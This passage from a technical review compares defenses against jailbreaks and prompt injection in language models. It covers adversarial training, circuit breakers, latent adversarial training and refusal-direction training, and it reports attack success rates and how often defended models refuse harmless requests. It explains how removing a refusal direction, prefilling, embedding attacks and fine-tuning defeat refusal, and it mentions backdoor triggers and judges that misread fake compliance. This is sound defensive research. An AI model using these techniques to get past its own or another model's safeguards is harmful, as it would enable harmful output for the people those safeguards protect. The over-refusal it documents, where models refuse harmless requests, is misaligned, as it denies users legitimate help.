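- The effect of a small radius can be tiny. If both singular values are 1, then $\epsilon = 0.05$ changes the fraction by less than 0.001%. The theorem's units are not those of a chat model, but nothing in the formula predicts a fall from 84.6% to 12.6%.

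The linear model and a chat model also differ in which attacks the training covers. In the linear model, a shift of $\rho$ in the input moves the embedding by at most $\sigma_{\max}\rho$, where $\sigma_{\max}$ is the largest singular value. If $\epsilon$ is at least that large, the training attacks include every test attack, so the nesting argument would predict some transfer. In a chat model, swapping a token can move its embedding far outside the training radius, as in the toy example of the square. The theorem therefore explains little about how CAT protects against changes that large, which is the main question.

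The theorem also does not cover usefulness. In Fu and Wang's formula for the trained model, predictions shrink toward zero as $\epsilon$ grows. A model that always predicts zero is immune to the attacker because its output does not depend on its input, much like a chat model that refuses every request.

### Regularizing the embedding matrix

The role of the singular values led Fu and Wang to propose ER-CAT (Embedding-Regularized continuous adversarial training), which adds a penalty for uneven singular values to CAT's loss:

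$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{ER-CAT}} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{CAT}} + \beta \sum_{i=1}^{d} (\sigma_i - \bar{\sigma})^2$$

where $\bar{\sigma}$ is their average. The penalty added between one and a half and three and a half minutes to training runs that took 6 to 16 minutes.

On Vicuna, ER-CAT had a higher win rate than CAT (65.13% versus 36.66%), but PAIR succeeded against it more often (16.0% versus 7.8%). On Llama-2, the two methods had about the same win rate, but ER-CAT lowered GCG's success rate from 23.6% to 15.6% and PAIR's from 13.4% to 4.6%. ER-CAT did worse overall on Llama-3.1, where the win rate fell from 45.71% to 29.74% and the success rates of most attacks changed little.

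It's unclear how much of this came from the penalty. Fu and Wang gave the adversarial loss a weight of 0.5 in CAT but only 0.1 in ER-CAT. A lower weight could by itself make a model more useful and less robust, as happened with Vicuna. Varying $\beta$ between 0.2 and 1.0 produced no consistent trend on Vicuna or Qwen2.5. Fu and Wang suspect that their optimizer's rescaling of gradients canceled out most of the change. Running ER-CAT without the penalty, with its other settings unchanged, would be a better test.

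### Combining rewritten prompts with perturbations

CAT searches only near the wording of the original request. A persuasive rewrite of that request can be far away in embedding space, which may be why PAIR often still works. MixAT, the method introduced in *MIXAT*, puts perturbations around rewritten requests too. If $\mathcal{R}(x)$ is the set of rewrites of a request $x$, the training attacks come from

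$$\mathcal{N}_{\text{MixAT}}(x) = \{x' + \delta : x' \in \mathcal{R}(x),\; \|\delta\|_2 \le \epsilon\}$$

The rewrites come from PAP, an attack in which a language model rewrites a request using one of 40 persuasion strategies. By default, training perturbs a rewrite in half of the batches and the plain request in the other half.

The MixAT paper compares its method with two simpler alternatives. PAP-AT trains on the rewrites without perturbing them. DualAT uses both kinds of attack separately, alternating between unperturbed rewrites and perturbed plain requests. The table gives results on 40 harmful requests. "Any attack" is the share of these for which the plain request or at least one of six attacks succeeded, and the last column is the share of 250 harmless but risky-sounding requests that the model answered.

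| Model | Training | PAIR | GCG | Any attack | Harmless requests answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr-7B | None | 97.5% | 85.0% | 100.0% | 98.8% |
| | CAT | 55.0% | 12.5% | 67.5% | 50.0% |
| | PAP-AT | 15.0% | 55.0% | 77.5% | 94.0% |
| | DualAT | 15.0% | 10.0% | 22.5% | 47.2% |
| | MixAT | 0.0% | 12.5% | 15.0% | 74.0% |
| Llama-3-8B | None | 67.5% | 47.5% | 90.0% | 98.0% |
| | CAT | 70.0% | 7.5% | 82.5% | 48.4% |
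| | PAP-AT | 22.5% | 52.5% | 70.0% | 84.4% |
| | DualAT | 25.0% | 20.0% | 37.5% | 32.8% |
| | MixAT | 2.5% | 22.5% | 25.0% | 40.0% |

On Llama-3, CAT, which perturbs embeddings, gave strong protection against GCG and none against PAIR, while PAP-AT, which trains on rewrites, did nearly the reverse. Each method alone left at least two thirds of requests open to some attack, and the combined methods did much better.

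The "any attack" column is closer to the worst-case success rate than the result for any single attack, because a real attacker can try several. By this measure, CAT looks much weaker than its GCG results suggest. The pattern also holds on larger models. On Qwen2.5-32B, CAT reduced GCG's success rate from 70.0% to 12.5%, but at least one attack still succeeded on 82.5% of requests. With MixAT, at least one attack succeeded on 7.5% of requests.

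PAP-AT and MixAT both used the same kind of rewrites in training, and neither used GCG strings, yet GCG succeeded on 52.5% of requests to Llama-3 after PAP-AT and 22.5% after MixAT. MixAT's perturbations therefore seem to have added protection against token-string attacks that the rewrites did not provide. Generating the attacks during training also helped. When the developers instead generated them all in advance on the original model, the share of requests to Llama-3 on which at least one attack succeeded rose from 25.0% to 52.5%.

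Adding some GCG strings to the training mix lowered GCG's success rate to 2.5% on both models in the table, and the rate at which any attack succeeded to 7.5% on Zephyr and 15.0% on Llama-3. It also made training take almost eight times as long. Without GCG strings, MixAT took less time to train than CAT because it ran for fewer steps.

Some of MixAT's robustness may come from refusing anything that looks risky. On Llama-3, it refused 60% of the harmless requests in the last column, compared with 2% for the original model and 16% for PAP-AT. The MixAT paper also reports that results vary between training runs, especially for models with middling success rates, so small differences in the table may be noise.

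### Concentrating on the hardest examples

CAT and MixAT average the loss over all attacks in a batch, so many easy examples can hide a few on which the model still fails. Zhang and colleagues developed WARDEN, which leaves the attacks alone and changes the average. It minimizes the loss under the worst reweighting of the examples that stays within a set distance of equal weights. With that distance measured by KL divergence, the loss becomes

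$$\lambda r + (\lambda + \kappa)\,\log\Big(\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \exp\Big(\frac{\mathcal{L}_i}{\lambda+\kappa}\Big)\Big)$$

where $\mathcal{L}_i$ is the loss on example $i$, $r$ is the permitted distance and $\kappa$ is a small constant for stability. The value of $\lambda$ determines how strongly the hard examples count. Suppose four examples have losses of 1, 1, 1 and 5. When $\lambda + \kappa = 10$, the hard example accounts for about a third of the weight, compared with a quarter in an ordinary average. When $\lambda + \kappa = 1$, it accounts for about 95%.

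WARDEN helped most where the original training had left the model highly vulnerable. On Mistral-7B, recalculating the best $\lambda$ at every step lowered CAPO's average attack success rate from 44.12% to 20.63%, with almost no change in usefulness. For CAT on the same model, the rate fell from 10.00% to 5.75%. On Llama-2, where CAT had barely improved on the undefended model's 11.25%, WARDEN reduced the average from 10.63% to 6.50%.

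Sometimes attacks succeeded less often just because the model refused more requests, including harmless ones. On Zephyr, WARDEN lowered CAPO's average attack success rate from 22.62% to 12.13%, but the share of simple harmless requests that the model answered fell from 97.5% to 47.5%. With one version of CAT, Llama-3 had a 0% success rate on every attack but answered only 65% of these harmless requests.

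The averages cover plain requests, human-written jailbreaks, AutoDAN and GCG. They leave out PAIR and the other attacks that rewrite a request for each target. CAT was weakest against those attacks in the MixAT experiments. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that emphasizing hard examples from one kind of attack doesn't guarantee robustness to very different ones.

### A contrary result from prompt injection

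In their October 2026 SecPO study, Chen and colleagues varied how long they optimized their adjustable vectors and whether they put them at random points in the injected text, between its sentences or at its end. None of the six combinations did as well as training on fixed text injections, which on its face is evidence against CAT.

However, that comparison used a weak test of six fixed injection templates, which resemble the fixed templates in the text training. Chen and colleagues also ran three adaptive attacks on the text-trained models: a genetic search, TAP, and PISmith, which trains an attacker model by reinforcement learning.

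| Training of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | Fixed templates | Genetic search | TAP | PISmith |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 98.1% | 100.0% | 100.0% | 98.7% |
| Fixed text, DPO | 1.8% | 89.1% | 84.6% | 95.1% |
| Perturbed embeddings, DPO | 2.2% to 7.0% | Not reported | Not reported | Not reported |
| Searched text, DPO | 2.3% | 29.2% | 31.9% | 23.5% |
| Searched text, SecPO loss | 1.4% | 12.3% | 12.2% | 7.0% |

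The model with a 1.8% attack success rate on fixed templates had almost no resistance to adaptive attacks. Training on text that a PAIR search had optimized against the current model gave a slightly higher attack success rate on the templates, 2.3%, but far better resistance to all three adaptive attacks. Small differences in the first column are therefore a poor guide to robustness under adaptive attack, where the best of the six embedding configurations might have done better or worse than training on fixed text.

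The two lines of work also addressed different questions. Xhonneux and colleagues mostly compared CAT with an undefended model. The embedding configurations in the SecPO study also did well by that standard, since the undefended model failed 98.1% of the time. But the text injections may account for most of that improvement, because fixed text alone lowered the failure rate to 1.8%, leaving little room for the perturbations to help. In the CAPO control experiment, by contrast, training without perturbations barely reduced GCG's success.

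Defending against jailbreaks and defending against prompt injections are also different tasks. A jailbreak defense can succeed by refusing, and several CAT models became more robust partly by refusing too much. A model facing a prompt injection has to ignore one instruction and still carry out the user's task, so refusing more often doesn't solve the problem. This may be why the embedding configurations made models less useful without improving on fixed-text training. They scored between 16.9% and 19.6% on AlpacaEval2, a test of instruction following, compared with 24.0% after fixed-text training.

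The choice of loss is another possible cause. All six configurations used DPO, which compares the new model with the original model's behavior on the injected input. Chen and colleagues argue that this ties the new model to an insecure one. Their SecPO loss instead gives the original model the input without the injection, and for searched text this change cut the success rate of the genetic search from 29.2% to 12.3%. CAPO similarly leaves the original model's input unperturbed. Chen and colleagues did not report results for perturbed embeddings with the SecPO loss.

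The perturbations also differed. CAT perturbs the embedding of every token in the request, whereas the SecPO experiments added ten new vectors, starting from the embeddings of common words such as "the" and "and". At the learning rate in those experiments, ten steps would move each coordinate by only about 0.005. Chen and colleagues tried one model and one learning rate, then continued with text attacks because the attackers they were defending against can only submit text. Searching for those attacks during training took 18 hours on 16 H200 GPUs, much more compute than CAT was designed to need.

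## Defenses that change internal representations

CAT perturbs only the vectors that enter a model's first layer. Other defenses train on activations deeper inside the model, where a fluent jailbreak and a string of gibberish may have the same effect. If they do, this training could also protect against text attacks that the developer never generated.

### The refusal direction

For every token, a language model keeps a running vector called the residual stream, and each layer adds its output to it. Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, looked for refusal in this stream. They averaged the activations on harmful requests, did the same for harmless requests, and took the difference:

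$$r = \mu_{\text{harmful}} - \mu_{\text{harmless}}$$

In each of 13 open chat models, with between 1.8 and 72 billion parameters, they found one such vector that controlled refusal. Adding it made the models refuse harmless requests, such as one about the benefits of yoga. Removing it made them answer harmful ones. Removal subtracts the part of each activation $x$ that lies along $\hat{r}$, which is $r$ scaled to length one:

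$$x' = x - \hat{r}\hat{r}^{\top}x$$

In two dimensions, if $\hat{r}$ is (1, 0), this turns the activation (3, 2) into (0, 2).

A single edit to the weights has exactly the same effect. The residual stream is a sum of everything the model has written to it, so removing a direction from the sum is the same as removing it from each term. For a matrix $W$ that writes to the stream, the edited version is

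$$W' = W - \hat{r}\hat{r}^{\top}W$$

In the two-dimensional example, this sets the first row of $W$ to zero, so the matrix can no longer write to the first coordinate. The activation edit and the weight edit are the two forms of abliteration. If a model still refuses after an attacker removes a particular direction from its activations, it must also refuse after the matching weight edit, so robustness to this one attack transfers from activations to weights.

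Arditi and colleagues compared the weight edit with text attacks on HarmBench. The GCG and PAIR tests used each model's default system prompt.

| Model | Edited weights, default system prompt | Edited weights, no system prompt | GCG | PAIR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 22.6% | 79.9% | 34.5% | 7.5% |
| Llama-2-70B | 4.4% | 62.9% | 36.0% | 7.5% |
| Qwen-7B | 79.2% | 74.8% | 79.5% | 58.0% |
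| Qwen-14B | 84.3% | 74.8% | 83.5% | 51.5% |

With the system prompt in place, the weight edit did worse than GCG on both Llama models. But anyone who can edit the weights can also leave out the system prompt, so the second column is a better measure of the risk they pose.

Later work found that a single direction does not fully describe refusal. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) computed directions for 11 categories of refusal and found that they differed. Steering along any of them, however, produced much the same trade-off between refusing harmful requests and refusing harmless ones. According to *Minionese* (2026), a study of multilingual safety, Wollschläger and colleagues found infinite families of directions that control refusal. Zhao and colleagues distinguished refusal from a model's internal representation of harmfulness, which can persist when a jailbreak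 suppresses refusal.

These extra directions do not seem to work as backups. When Coalson and Hong (2026), in *Fail-Closed Alignment for Large Language Models*, removed a single difference-in-means direction from four models and asked plain harmful questions, attack success rates ranged from 60.0% to 92.0%.

### Circuit breakers

The circuit breaker method of Zou and colleagues targets the activations a model has while it writes a harmful answer, rather than its decision to refuse. Their main version, representation rerouting, trains a copy of the model with LoRA and compares its activations with those of the frozen original:

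$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{reroute}} = \max\big(0,\ \cos(h_{\text{orig}}(x_s),\, h_\theta(x_s))\big), \qquad \mathcal{L}_{\text{retain}} = \big\|h_{\text{orig}}(x_r) - h_\theta(x_r)\big\|_2$$

Here $x_s$ is a harmful example, $x_r$ is one whose behavior the developer wants to keep, and $h$ stands for the activations at chosen layers. The rerouting loss is 1 if the activations on harmful text point in the same direction as the original model's, and 0 once they are at right angles to them. The retain loss penalizes any change in activations on ordinary conversations and, for Llama-3, on existing refusals. Training starts with all the weight on the rerouting loss and ends with equal weight on both.

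A model that already refuses harmful requests rarely produces the activations that this training needs to change. Zou and colleagues therefore deleted the requests that preceded harmful replies, so that nothing triggered a refusal before the model processed the harmful text.

They describe the method as "attack-agnostic". Their argument is that an attack may take any form, but to succeed it has to make the model produce harmful content, and the activations behind that content do not depend on how the attacker got there. Disrupting those activations should therefore stop attacks the developer has never seen. The original results seemed to support this:

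| Attack | Llama-3-8B, undefended | Llama-3-8B, circuit breakers | Mistral-7B, circuit breakers |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 12.4% | 1.2% | 4.9% |
| PAIR | 18.7% | 7.5% | 23.3% |
| TAP-Transfer | 17.4% | 2.1% | 17.5% |
| GCG | 44.5% | 2.5% | 11.2% |
| Prefilling | 84.9% | 3.3% | 4.9% |
| Embedding attack | 80.4% | 9.6% | 15.7% |
| Refusal-direction attack | 91.2% | 8.7% | 6.2% |

Circuit breakers barely reduced the models' usefulness, with MT-Bench scores falling from 8.05 to 8.00 for Llama-3 and from 7.60 to 7.53 for Mistral. Unlike R2D2, they also gave strong protection against prefilling, which makes sense because their training uses harmful replies already in progress.

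The argument assumes that the harmful activations in training resemble the ones an attack will produce. Zou and colleagues tested part of this assumption by training separate models on six categories of harm. Each model did well on its own category, but its protection on the others depended on how similar they were to its training data, so even a defense that isn't tied to particular attacks can depend on the topics it was trained on.

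Another defense leaves the model unchanged and trains a small classifier, or probe, to read its activations and stop harmful replies. On Mistral, the better of two probes allowed 13.0% of embedding attacks to succeed, slightly fewer than circuit breakers did. But the attacker in that test did not know about the probe.

### The embedding retest

Schwinn and Geisler reran the embedding test with the original code and judge, but improved the optimization and gave the search a better starting point. Because of its starting point, the original search could make the model begin an agreeing reply and then trail off into filler characters. The judge would count such a reply as a success for the defense.

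| Embedding test | Mistral-7B, circuit breakers | Llama-3-8B, circuit breakers |
|---|---|---|
| Original evaluation | 15.7% | 9.6% |
| Better optimization and starting point | 57.2% | 51.7% |
| The same, with 20 replies sampled per request | 100% | 100% |

The last row counts a request as broken if any of the 20 replies was harmful, which makes success easier for the attacker. The middle row is the fairer comparison with the original evaluation, and it already shows that the original greatly underestimated the risk. Schwinn and Geisler checked 20 of the successes by hand and found one error by the judge, on a request that still counted as broken because of other replies.

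The same attack also succeeded on 100% of requests to three models without circuit breakers, so it cannot measure how much the defense helped. A defense could make weaker attacks much harder and still fail every time against this one. The retest does disprove the claim that circuit breakers prevent harmful output whatever the attacker does. It also makes the refusal-direction attack's low success rates weaker evidence of robustness, because an attacker who controls the activations can reproduce any embedding attack. The later text attack by Nasr and colleagues also succeeded every time, so the weakness was not limited to embeddings.

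Schwinn and Geisler call embedding attacks an unrealistically strong threat model for closed models. They consider the attacks mainly relevant to open models, but also useful as a sanity check on claims of high robustness.

The earlier experiments by Schwinn and colleagues show why this level matters for open models. They optimized one set of vectors on 130 harmful requests to Llama-2 and tested it on the remaining three quarters of the dataset. After 30 iterations, the attack succeeded 88.8% of the time, the same rate as fine-tuning for 50 iterations. After 90 iterations, it reached 93.6%. The attack also needed less memory than fine-tuning and no examples of harmful answers. The comparison covers only one fine-tuning setup, but it suggests that an attacker with a downloaded model may not need to change the weights.

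They also attacked a version of Llama-2 that other researchers had trained to forget the Harry Potter books. The original model answered 34.5% of questions about the books correctly, and the unlearned one 3.6%. Embedding attacks raised the unlearned model's score to 30.9%, counting a question as answered if any attempt was right. Sampling 100 replies to each question without an attack reached 27.8%. Repeated sampling could therefore recover much of the knowledge, and the embedding attack added little.

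### Latent adversarial training

Latent adversarial training (LAT) works like CAT but perturbs the activations between layers. Sheshadri, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs*, describe the model as two functions. The early layers $f_\theta$ turn the prompt into activations, and the later layers $g_\theta$ turn those into a reply. In lightly adapted notation, the attacker and the developer solve

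$$\delta^* = \arg\min_{\|\delta\|_2 \le \epsilon} \mathcal{L}\big(g_\theta(f_\theta(x)+\delta),\, \tilde{y}\big), \qquad \min_\theta\ \mathcal{L}\big(g_\theta(f_\theta(x)+\delta^*),\, y\big)$$

where $\tilde{y}$ is a harmful reply and $y$ a safe one. The attacker finds a small change to the activations that makes the harmful reply likely, and the developer then trains the model to give the safe reply despite that change. Earlier versions of LAT were untargeted, meaning that the attacker only made the safe reply less likely. Against some attacks, untargeted training worked about as well, but against others it was much worse.

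In practice, Sheshadri and colleagues perturbed four layers at once, with a separate limit on each, and changed only the activations at the prompt's tokens. Their jailbreak defense combined LAT with refusal training, which used toward and away losses, and with perturbed embeddings. They also trained on harmless conversations or penalized changes to the model's behavior on them. These are the attack success rates on Llama-3-8B, averaged over three training runs:

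| Attack | Undefended | Refusal training | Refusal training, perturbed embeddings and LAT |
|---|---|---|---|
| PAIR | 8.9% | 14.3% | 3.3% |
| Prefilling | 48.8% | 13.5% | 6.8% |
| AutoPrompt (token search) | 15.1% | 1.0% | 0.0% |
| GCG | 19.7% | 3.9% | 0.9% |
| Many harmful examples plus GCG | 16.5% | 3.3% | 0.0% |

Refusal training accounted for most of the gain against token attacks, and perturbations accounted for the gain against PAIR. This comparison cannot separate the effect of LAT from that of the perturbed embeddings. On Llama-2, where Sheshadri and colleagues also tested the version without LAT, the full combination was the most robust on average. It used about 36 times fewer GPU-hours than R2D2. All these attack success rates may be too high, because a manual check suggested that, in some cases, most of the replies the judge marked as successful attacks were not.

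A different experiment gives clearer evidence of transfer from activations to text. Sheshadri and colleagues took five models with backdoors, which made harmful answers likely when the prompt contained a secret trigger phrase. They trained the models to prefer harmless answers, without using the trigger, then scored the replies with a reward model that gives safer answers higher scores. On one model, the score with the trigger present was −12.9 before training, −8.7 after preference training with DPO, and 2.7 after DPO with LAT. Without the trigger, both trained versions scored about 4.3 to 4.4. LAT had protected the model against a trigger that this training never included. A backdoor is a single planted weakness, so this result does not imply protection against someone searching for new jailbreaks.

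LAT also slowed relearning, a simple attack on the weights. After training Zephyr-7B to forget hazardous biology and cybersecurity, Sheshadri and colleagues fine-tuned it for up to 20 steps on two examples of the forgotten material. This closed 74.7% of the gap between the unlearned and original models' test scores with ordinary unlearning methods, and 59.9% with LAT. For one method, the biology score rose to 63.0% without LAT and 55.4% with it, compared with 62.5% for the original model. LAT made the knowledge harder to recover but far from inaccessible, since fine-tuning on so little data still restored much of it.

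### Removing the refusal direction during training

LAT has to search for each perturbation, whereas refusal feature adversarial training (ReFAT) uses a fixed one, removing the refusal direction and training the model to refuse anyway. Yu, Hambardzumyan and colleagues (2024), in *Robust LLM safeguarding via refusal feature adversarial training*, based the method on evidence that text jailbreaks have a similar effect. On three models, they measured how GCG, PAIR, AutoDAN and human-written templates shifted the activations of harmful prompts. On average, successful attacks of all four kinds moved the activations away from the refusal direction much more than expected by chance.

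They then reran the successful prompts while holding the refusal component at its usual level for harmful requests, and nearly all the attacks stopped working. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because adding the refusal direction makes models refuse harmless requests too. Restoring it might therefore force a refusal regardless of why the attack worked. Coalson and Hong later ran a control on a version of Gemma2-9B. Restoring the direction cut the success rate of one text attack to 0.0%, while adding a random vector of the same size left it at 80.0%. The direction clearly matters, but jailbreaks may also work in other ways besides suppressing it.

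In training, ReFAT changes each activation $h$ on a harmful request to

$$h' = h - \hat{r}\hat{r}^{\top}h + \bar{r}$$

where $\bar{r}$ is the average component along the refusal direction for harmless requests. The added term makes the request look harmless along that direction. Setting the component to zero instead had damaged the model in early experiments. ReFAT recalculates the direction for each batch, because it can shift as the weights change.

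Yu and colleagues report that ReFAT made three models significantly more robust to a range of attacks, with much less computation than existing adversarial training. Coalson and Hong could not reliably reproduce these results and found no official code. They instead tested DeepRefusal, a related method that removes the refusal direction at random layers and tokens and also trains against prefilling.

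### Spreading refusal over several directions

Training a model to refuse without one direction may just move refusal to another. An attacker can then look for the new direction in the finished model. Coalson and Hong call this kind of design fail-open, because one failure disables the whole safeguard. Their fail-closed method tries to build backups through repeated training:

1. Search for a direction whose removal stops the current model from refusing.
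2. Remove it from the activations on harmful requests, together with every direction found in earlier rounds.
3. Train the model to refuse under these conditions, while keeping its replies to harmless requests close to the original model's.

If the columns of $Q$ are perpendicular unit vectors spanning all the directions found so far, the removal step replaces each activation $h$ with $h - QQ^{\top}h$. The training loss in each round is

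$$-\log f_\theta\big(y \mid x;\ Q \text{ removed}\big) \;+\; \lambda\, \mathrm{KL}\big(f_{\theta_0}(\cdot \mid x_u)\,\big\|\,f_\theta(\cdot \mid x_u)\big)$$

where $y$ is a refusal, $x_u$ a harmless request and $f_{\theta_0}$ the original model. The directions are present as usual in the second term. After ten rounds, the developers keep the version that does best on a separate set of harmful prompts.

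Across five models and six text attacks, the average attack success rate was 1.6% for the fail-closed models, compared with 2.1% for LAT, 3.3% for DeepRefusal and 4.5% for CAT. The difference from LAT could be due to chance, but the fail-closed models answered more of the harmless test requests (88.5%) than the LAT models did (77.6%).

Coalson and Hong also attacked the trained models' activations, which allows a direct comparison between access levels. They removed a single direction, either calculated from average activations or found by gradient search, then asked plain harmful questions. The last column gives the share of 50 harmless but risky-sounding requests that each model answered.

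| Model | Training | Text attacks, average | Average-based direction removed | Searched direction removed | Harmless requests answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | None | 10.9% | 92.0% | 93.0% | 98% |
| | CAT | 3.0% | 0.0% | 13.5% | 18% |
| | LAT | 2.0% | 51.5% | 23.5% | 60% |
| | DeepRefusal | 1.8% | 16.0% | 37.5% | 70% |
| | Fail-closed | 0.5% | 0.0% | 17.0% | 92% |
| Gemma2-2B | None | 40.9% | 91.0% | 93.0% | 98% |
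| | CAT | 3.4% | 0.5% | 1.0% | 64% |
| | LAT | 3.3% | 56.5% | 37.0% | 76% |
| | DeepRefusal | 2.5% | 0.0% | 22.0% | 34% |
| | Fail-closed | 1.1% | 0.0% | 1.5% | 88% |

The four defenses perform within a few points of one another against text attacks, but against activation attacks they range from almost complete protection to failure on more than half of requests. A low success rate for text attacks is therefore weak evidence that a defense will hold when an attacker edits the model's activations.

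The training level also does not predict the outcome. LAT trains against perturbed activations, yet on these two models it did worse against removal than CAT, which perturbs only the embeddings. On Gemma2-9B the order was reversed, with LAT at 0.5% or below and CAT at 25.0% for the searched direction. LAT may have done worse on the first two models because it limits the size of its perturbations, while removing a whole direction can be a larger change. CAT's good result on Llama-3 may be partly because it refuses nearly anything that sounds risky.

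The fail-closed results on Llama-3 also depend heavily on whether the attacker can search again. Removing all ten directions found during training raised the success rate on plain requests from 0% to only 1%, but removing one new direction, found by searching the finished model, raised it to 17.0%. The model no longer needed the original ten directions to refuse, but it still relied somewhat on others.

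The gap was larger with prefilling, in which Coalson and Hong started each reply with 5 to 25 tokens of an agreeing answer. Fail-closed training cut the attack's average success rate across all five models from 49.6% to 21.7%. After training, the rate was at most 5.5% on the two Gemma models and Qwen2.5-14B, but it stayed between 83.5% and 87.5% on Llama-3-8B. Text attacks had succeeded least often on Llama-3-8B, and prefilling requires only slightly more access than they do.

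The training objective is a partial explanation. Fail-closed training rewards refusals that start at the beginning of a reply, whereas circuit breakers disrupt harmful text already underway. Circuit breakers had a prefilling rate of 3.3% on the same base model. But the fail-closed objective was enough for three other models, so something about Llama-3 must matter too.

Text-level attacks also succeeded more often when the attacker had more attempts. With up to 7,200 random variations of each request, an attacker succeeded on 14.0% and 12.0% of requests against the fail-closed versions of Llama-2-7B and Gemma2-2B, while the six main attacks averaged about 1%. The same attack succeeded on 98.0% and 82.0% of requests against the undefended models.

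### Honeypots and disagreement between judges

A defense can also try to make its failures less useful to the attacker. Simko, Pandey and colleagues (2026), in *Training with Honeypots*, generated replies that look like compliance but contain nothing anyone could act on. They trained models to avoid both these honeypots and real harmful answers, but to prefer the honeypot if the defense fails:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{pref}} = -\log \sigma\big(\beta\,[\,s_\theta(y_{\text{honeypot}}) - s_\theta(y_{\text{harmful}}) - m\,]\big)$$

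Here $s_\theta$ is a reply's average log probability per token, $\sigma$ is the logistic function, $m$ sets how much more likely the honeypot should be, and $\beta$ controls how sharply the loss responds.

The honeypots first served as a test of the judges. HarmBench's judge flagged 96.2% of the real harmful answers and 90.6% of the honeypots. WildGuard, another common judge, flagged slightly more honeypots than real answers. A reasoning model told to look for usable guidance flagged 78.2% of the real answers and 36.1% of the honeypots. People rated the real answers 3.38 out of 4 for actionability and the honeypots 1.50. The standard judges seem to detect that a reply addresses a harmful topic without refusing, but they often miss whether it would help anyone.

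Simko and colleagues added honeypots to circuit breakers and to a simpler threshold defense, which penalizes the model whenever its loss on a harmful reply falls below a fixed value. A threshold of 5, for example, corresponds to giving each token a probability of about 0.7%. They tested the results against three attacks:

- The individual embedding attack optimizes vectors for one request at a time, aiming for an agreeing start to the reply.
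- The adaptive text attack uses reinforcement learning to improve its prompts and can also write a short opening for the reply.
- The shared-prefix attack optimizes one pair of vectors on a large set of detailed harmful answers, then reuses it for every request.

These are the average success rates across four judges:

| Model | Defense | Individual embedding attack | Adaptive text attack | Shared embedding prefix |
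|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | None | 72.0% | 84.9% | 90.0% |
| | Threshold | 51.6% | 78.6% | 80.0% |
| | Threshold and honeypots | 30.6% | 59.9% | 87.0% |
| | Circuit breakers | 51.8% | 47.4% | 77.0% |
| | Circuit breakers and honeypots | 46.5% | 54.6% | 92.0% |
| Qwen-3-8B | None | 59.0% | 77.3% | 86.0% |
| | Threshold | 33.1% | 74.0% | 56.0% |
| | Threshold and honeypots | 25.9% | 53.0% | 61.0% |
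| | Circuit breakers | 45.8% | 72.8% | 77.0% |
| | Circuit breakers and honeypots | 32.6% | 55.1% | 53.0% |

The text attack beat the individual embedding attack in nine of the ten rows. By the nesting argument, the lower embedding figures reflect a weaker search. The shared prefix also beat the individual embedding attack in every row, though both used the same kind of access.

Tuning a defense against embedding attacks did not reliably improve it against other attacks. The researchers chose the honeypot settings that worked best against individual embedding attacks, then used them unchanged in the text test. For circuit breakers on Llama-3, honeypots lowered the success rate of embedding attacks by about 5 points but raised that of text attacks by about 7. The threshold defense improved against both kinds of attack but became weaker against the shared prefix.

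The averages also hide large disagreements between judges. For circuit breakers without honeypots on Llama-3, the success rates were:

| Judge | Individual embedding attack | Adaptive text attack |
|---|---|---|
| WildGuard | 97.6% | 98.0% |
| HarmBench | 48.8% | 38.1% |
| JailJudge | 48.8% | 40.7% |
| StrongREJECT | 12.2% | 24.7% |
| Actionability judge | 12.2% | 12.7% |

The embedding attack scores higher than the text attack under HarmBench's judge, lower under StrongREJECT, and about the same under the actionability judge. The text attack may score higher under StrongREJECT because it used the StrongREJECT score as its reward. Under WildGuard, embedding attacks had a 98.0% success rate against the undefended model, and circuit breakers barely reduced it. Under the actionability judge, circuit breakers cut the rate from 36.0% to 12.2%.

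Six outside AI safety researchers also rated replies from the Qwen-3 models under the text attack. Adding honeypots to circuit breakers lowered average actionability from 1.95 to 0.84 out of 4 but raised the share of refusals from 25% to 57%. Some of the improvement therefore came from refusing more often, rather than from giving less useful answers when the defense failed.

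## Whether jailbreak-resistant models withstand changes to their weights

LAT made unlearned knowledge somewhat harder to restore, but the attacker in that test fine-tuned for at most 20 steps on two examples. Someone who downloads a model can use far more data, try many settings and keep whichever works best. A defense trained against attacks on text, embeddings or activations may offer much less protection against that attacker.

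### How fine-tuning undoes refusal

Refusal training teaches a model to decline harmful requests but leaves most of its knowledge in place. An attacker who fine-tunes the model on harmful answers therefore only needs to stop it from refusing, not teach it chemistry or hacking. The abliteration results suggest that a small change is enough, since removing one direction made 13 models answer harmful requests. Training a model to forget dangerous knowledge isn't a reliable defense either, because Che and colleagues reversed the effects of state-of-the-art unlearning methods within 16 steps of fine-tuning.

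A single small step of fine-tuning changes the model's refusal loss by about

$$\Delta \mathcal{L}_{\text{refuse}} \approx -\eta \; \nabla \mathcal{L}_{\text{refuse}} \cdot \nabla \mathcal{L}_{\text{new}}$$

where $\eta$ is the step size, $\mathcal{L}_{\text{refuse}}$ is low when the model refuses harmful requests, and $\mathcal{L}_{\text{new}}$ is the loss on the new training data. Both gradients are with respect to the weights. If the new data consists of harmful answers, the two gradients tend to point in opposite directions, because making an answer more likely makes a refusal less likely. Their product is then negative, and each step weakens refusal.

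With harmless data, the product can be positive or negative. Training might leave refusal intact, but if it starts to weaken refusal, nothing in $\mathcal{L}_{\text{new}}$ corrects the damage. Losing a learned behavior this way is called catastrophic forgetting.

Researchers first demonstrated harmful fine-tuning attacks in 2023. Besides the group that jailbroke GPT-3.5 with 10 training examples, *Vaccine* (Huang, Hu and Liu, 2024) lists three others that reported such attacks that year.

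The effect of fine-tuning on harmless data is less clear. Huang and colleagues found that it did not effectively break refusal training on any of the three tasks they tried. Hossain and colleagues fine-tuned models on text from books and found that they became more harmful while losing little capability. But they reported the most harmful result from many settings, which shows the worst case rather than what a typical developer would cause by accident. The damage was also much smaller than with harmful data. On a scale from 0 to 1, Llama-3-8B-Instruct had an average harmfulness score of 0.35 after fine-tuning on harmless data and 0.85 after malicious attacks.

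### How TamperBench tests a model

Those scores come from TamperBench, the broadest test of this kind. Hossain and colleagues attacked 21 open models from the Llama 3, Qwen3 and Mistral families, with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters. Five were versions of Llama-3-8B-Instruct with added defenses.

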